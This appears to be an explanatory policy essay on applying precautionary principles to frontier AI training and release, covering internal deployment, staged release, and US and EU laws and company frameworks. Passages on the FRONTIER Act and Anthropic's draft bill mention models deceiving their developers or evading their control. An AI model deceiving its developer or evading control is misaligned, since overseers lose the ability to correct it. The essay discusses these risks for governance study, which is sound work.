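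A regional blackout is not a catastrophe by Sunstein's definition, so the catastrophic-harm principle would leave most AI agents that run power grids to ordinary safety rules. It would apply if one failure could kill hundreds of thousands of people, for instance because the same agent ran the grids of several countries.

The clearest case for a ban is an agent with authority to launch nuclear weapons. The worst outcome is intolerable, nobody can estimate its probability well, and a country gains little by removing the person who makes the decision. This case nearly meets Gardiner's conditions for maximin. An agent that runs a power network is a harder case, because it might prevent blackouts as well as cause them. A less drastic precaution than a ban is to keep engineers who can run the network by hand and have them practice.

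A ban on all agents in critical systems could fail the consistency test. If attackers use automated tools to break into hospitals and water supplies, defenders who have to approve every response by hand may be too slow.

### When the developer is the user

Companies usually use their most advanced models themselves before anyone else can, and *Closed Doors*-style secrecy is not needed for this to matter.

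*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is a report on how to govern internal deployment. Even a company that is open about its plans may give a model more freedom in-house than the model would have with any customer.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how using a model inside the company differs from releasing it publicly. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A model may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Outsiders see none of this unless the company tells them, whereas a public release soon attracts complaints, news coverage and independent tests.

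Internal deployment makes training and release harder to separate because a model in use can help to make the next one. Suppose a government requires an assessment of every training run above a certain amount of computation, and another before every public release. A company uses a model internally to find a training method that needs a tenth of the computation. The training run for the next model might then fall below the limit, and the company could again use the model only internally. Neither assessment would take place, although the company's models had become much more capable.

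Kwon and Casper add that internal systems can change continuously, because no customers depend on a fixed version. A single assessment may therefore soon be out of date. It would make more sense to require a new assessment whenever a model gets a significant new permission, such as starting training runs without approval or changing the code that monitors it.

The irreversible-harm principle would forbid using a model to direct most of a company's research with little supervision if the model's discoveries could lead to systems that nobody could control. It would usually allow using a model to write code for engineers to check.

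### The cryptography findings

Testing a model can produce dangerous knowledge. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

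Officials described the danger in somewhat different ways. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Three agencies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both assessments could be true if an attack would be difficult today but easier later.

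A ban on release would not have prevented these discoveries, and deleting the models would not undo them. But this doesn't show that the companies were wrong to run the tests. The weaknesses had always existed in the mathematics, so someone else could have found them and told nobody. The companies told the government, restricted access to the findings and brought forward their own move to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. A ban on such tests might fail the consistency test, because it could leave everyone exposed to an attacker who ignored it.

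The case for delaying an open-weight release of these models is much stronger. People could use the delay to replace vulnerable systems, so it would be useful even if researchers learned nothing more about the models. It would also have a natural end, once enough important systems had moved to the newer standards.

### Harm that builds up through dependence

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes sudden, "decisive" AI catastrophes from gradual, "accumulative" ones, and illustrates the gradual kind with a story set in 2040. In the story, convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. This thought experiment is not evidence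 that such a collapse is likely, but failures do spread this way through financial markets and power grids.

A regulator who judges one deployment at a time could miss this kind of harm. Suppose a country has 100 banks of equal size, and each can replace its payments staff with the same hosted model. If up to 20 banks lost their payments systems at once, the others could cope, but if more did, wages would go unpaid and shops would run out of food.

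Regulators can use the narrowed principles to catch accumulated harm, but only if they judge each deployment together with those already in place. A regulator who considers only what would happen if one bank's system failed will approve all 100 applications, while one who also counts the banks already using the model will stop at 20, provided someone knows that 20 is the limit.

Finding the limit is harder. Vredenburgh points out that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had been reducing their cash reserves for years. They could borrow from one another when they ran short, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules. She suggests learning from the stress tests central banks now use to see how well banks would survive a shock. A regulator could have several banks switch off the AI model for a day and see whether they could still make payments.

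Dependence also makes a use harder to undo. Hosted access is easy to withdraw in its first month, but once the banks have dismissed their payments staff, withdrawing the model could cause the collapse that regulators want to prevent. The irreversible-harm principle can apply here because each bank that loses its staff makes withdrawal harder. It supports requiring banks to keep a working alternative while one still exists.

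Restricting open-weight releases could leave more people dependent on a few companies' servers. This is a reason to limit the restriction to models with dangerous abilities, and to delay releases instead of banning them permanently.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can give a model to a few trusted users, then to paying customers, and only later publish the weights, if at all. At each stage before publication, the developer learns more while it can still withdraw the model. This is a good way to apply the irreversible-harm principle, because some people benefit from the model while others study it.

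Developers already restrict or stage releases to some extent. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities and gave it only to selected partners, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30 and to everyone 13 days later. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model in October and published its weights in November.

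A limited release may only briefly delay wider access to a model's abilities. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the Chinese model did about as well in new simulated cyberattacks as a leading closed model from June. Anyone could therefore download a model with roughly that level of ability about seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

A stage can also be too small to reveal a rare danger. If 10,000 people use a model without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 3,300 users, at the 95 percent confidence level. Among 100 million users, that would mean about 30,000 incidents. Trusted partners are less likely than the public to include anyone who wants to do harm, so their good record is weak evidence of what criminals would do.

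The last step, from hosted access to published weights, is the hardest to test in advance. A hosted model may have a good record because its developer blocks dangerous requests and bans the people who make them, but those protections disappear when someone downloads the weights. Before publishing the weights, the developer would have to let testers attack an unprotected version in a secure setting, and be willing to cancel the release if the attacks succeeded.

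Staged release is least useful against dependence, which takes years to develop. A hospital that has used a model for a month still has staff who remember how to work without it. Someone would have to test the hospital again five years later to find out whether that is still true.

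## Do current laws and company rules put precautions on training or on release?

As of December 2026, the frontier AI laws of the European Union, California and New York regulate release much more than training. None requires a developer to get permission before a training run. Proposals before US lawmakers go further, and a few would let officials slow development.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will be passed. The developer must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

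The size of a training run triggers the EU AI Act's duties, but the duties apply to models that developers put on the European market. The Act exempts research and development before that point. The Commission can call on a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it cannot approve or refuse a training run. From August 2026, it can also fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

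A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers earlier stages. Developers can show they comply with the Act by signing the Code (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that describes how they find, measure and reduce catastrophic risks. They also promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, with a margin of safety. The Code explicitly endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists lack the data to assess fully. But each company decides what is acceptable, and it can refuse to sign, as Meta did.

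The Code resembles a mild catastrophic-harm principle because it focuses on mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. The Act is broader, because its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights that may be far less severe than a catastrophe. EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, so cost limits the precautions that either can require.

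### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have started training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

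SB 53 requires a company to explain in its framework how it reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It doesn't require this for the decision to train a model. Officials can't use the law to block a model, but they can seek fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. For the smallest company with these duties, one maximum fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company that has promised only to "consider" a pause doesn't break that promise by continuing.

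New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Illinois has since enacted a law too, and all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's comparison, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

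In terms of the earlier worked example, these states require a study but let the project start before anyone has read it. Officials may learn that a model is dangerous only after its weights are public. The laws therefore follow neither narrowed principle, though the information they produce would help a government apply one later. They take cost into account mainly through the revenue threshold, which exempts small companies from the heaviest duties.

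The state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Sunstein's definition requires thousands of times more deaths. The difference matters little while the laws require only disclosure, but a regulator who could ban models at the states' threshold could block many that could not cause a catastrophe as Sunstein defines it.

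*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, compares these definitions with a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. The draft leaves out the words "single incident". If 60 criminals each used the same model to steal $20 million, the total damage of $1.2 billion could count under the draft but not under the state laws. The draft also defines a "critical safety incident" without requiring actual harm, while the state laws generally require some. The theft of a model's weights that had not yet been used would probably fall outside the state definition, although a warning would be most useful at that point.

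### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that would go beyond disclosure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What officials could control | Closest principle |
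|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Models found to be dangerous | Catastrophic-harm |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Every release of an advanced model | Irreversible-harm |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Internal use, release and the pace of development | Both |

The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, is the least demanding of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The bill's text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, covers both development and deployment of frontier AI. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

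The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have required companies to report stolen weights, a loss of control, or a model that deceived its developer to get around controls, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*. All of these can happen before release, so the reporting rules would have applied during training too. The text would also have given a new official 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

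Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would effectively write the Trump administration's current approach into law. The bill resembles the irreversible-harm principle because independent organizations would test the model while the developer could still withhold it. Testing before release is most useful for open-weight models, but it would do little about a model that escaped during training or one that the developer kept in-house to design its successor.

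The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release. This would partly close the gap Kwon and Casper identified, in which a company could use one model after another in-house without any outside check. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The bill would also include civil penalties and require companies to report incidents, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

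The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that could directly limit training. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, could make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs" to development. Those inputs presumably include computing power, and a limit on it could apply before a training run began. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

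CAISI would not have to use these powers. The bill would give the government a way to slow development and let it decide later whether to use it, which is close to what Barnett recommends. How much cost limited the precautions would depend largely on the standards. US agencies generally have to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, so cost would probably affect the standards more than it would affect an emergency order.

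The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is delay, since most of its measures would not start for 18 months. By the estimates Barnett cites, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability would fall by a factor of between 5 and 465 in that time, and any computing limit would have to allow for that fall.

### Powers for an imminent danger

SAFE AI would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary the power to order a halt in an emergency, which Jacobs describes as models posing "a serious and immediate danger".

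Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model's release or use only under a similar condition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report such a risk.

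This combines a low damage condition with a demanding knowledge condition, the reverse of a catastrophic-harm principle. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that has a 5 percent chance of helping someone, within three years, start a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected loss is 50,000 lives, but officials might not be able to call the danger imminent. By the time the danger was imminent, anyone could have a copy of the model.

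Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Requiring harm to be imminent does protect companies from officials who might use an emergency power for political reasons. That is a good reason to require imminence for orders issued without a full review, but not when there is time to test a model before release.

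Even an emergency power needs a definite trigger. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that officials would have to know what evidence is enough to act, who can give the order and whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure.

A July 2026 bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). This requirement fits the irreversible-harm principle because it preserves the option to intervene without itself stopping any system. However, developers could not comply for downloaded copies of open-weight models.

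### Limits on self-improvement

Several proposals target AI that helps build its successors, so they would affect a company's research before it had a new model to release.

Parekh (2026) reports in the industry newsletter *AI* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a legal "speed limit" on this process, and that his company already applies a 14-day version internally.

On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced two stronger measures. One is a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). Another, SB 27, would limit the share of computing power that companies can devote to AI research, require minimum spending on safety and security, and make developers wait before using a new model for AI research (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). The state could later restrict how fast capabilities grow, or set an absolute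 ceiling on them.

The waiting period directly applies the irreversible-harm principle, and a short one causes little loss. In the earlier example, a year's delay caused a loss of 10, so two weeks would cause a loss of about 0.4. If the possible loss from harm were 30,000, waiting would be worthwhile whenever the probability of harm was above about 0.0013 percent. But two weeks of testing might not reveal a problem that appears only after months of use.

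Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, would not have endorsed SB 27 a year earlier, because he would have worried that California would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now accepts that risk because he thinks AI could be improving itself in less than a year. Someone who expects slower progress could accept his reasoning and still prefer to wait for a better bill. California can influence the many companies that do business in the state, but it cannot make developers elsewhere slow down.

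In September, members of Congress led by Bernie Sanders proposed a much more severe measure, a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Maximin or the ruin test could support such a ban if enforcing it were safer than allowing superintelligence, but option value supports a permanent ban less than a temporary one.

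### What companies promise

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published an evaluation of the safety frameworks of 12 companies. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes, and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for decisions.

In the model framework, a company first states how much risk it will accept, then pairs each sign of danger with a required level of protection. For example, if tests show that a model could help an amateur make a virus, the company might have to block nearly all requests for such help and protect the model's weights from theft by a powerful state. The company should commit in advance to pausing development or deployment if it can't achieve that protection, until it can.

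Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the industry's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall comes from measures that at least one competitor has already promised.

Few of the 12 companies firmly commit to stopping development. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. All scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they will tolerate. For loss of control, they usually describe research they hope to do rather than safeguards they will use.

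Some companies also measure their risk against what competitors have released. If every new model can be 10 percent riskier than the riskiest one already available, these small increases can more than double the tolerated risk after eight releases.

Stelling and colleagues scored the promises in the documents, which can differ from what companies do. OpenAI paused some training in 2026 without having strictly promised to. Anthropic, by contrast, had committed to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate, but Time magazine reported in February 2026 that it had replaced this with a promise to delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under maximin, a single company has little reason to stop if its rivals will carry on, so the condition about rivals has some logic, but it also means that a company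 in second place might never have to stop.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and before release. Under Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, the company reviews the safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical level of capability, and before large-scale internal use of a model that could greatly accelerate AI research.

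Company frameworks like OpenAI's work like catastrophic-harm principles with a plausibility threshold, because companies add precautions once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. OpenAI's framework is meant for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also accounts for the cost of precautions, partly by allowing the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

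### Agreed limits on capability

The leading companies could remove that competitive pressure by all accepting the same limits. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards to keep people "in control of the future", as Hashim and colleagues report. Under their plan, as described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would change over time.

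Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. That is a catastrophic-harm principle under which no benefit would justify the worst case. The limits themselves are closer to the irreversible-harm principle, because developers would stop at each stage to show what they had learned.

Their suggested measure, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the *N* words of a passage the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, its perplexity is

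(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>.

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If the probability rises to one in five, perplexity falls to 5. Developers can measure perplexity repeatedly during training and often predict it beforehand, so a limit on it could stop a run before the model was finished. Tests of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack are harder to use this way, because the ability may appear only late in training or when someone gives the model new tools.

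Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's perplexity figures on December 4 and offered to collaborate. But in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer can train a model to answer questions or use a computer much better without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and its perplexity may even get worse.

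Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI partly paused in August. Companies could comply with the limit and still build more capable agents, so an agreement would also have to require repeated, direct tests of what those agents can do as training continues.
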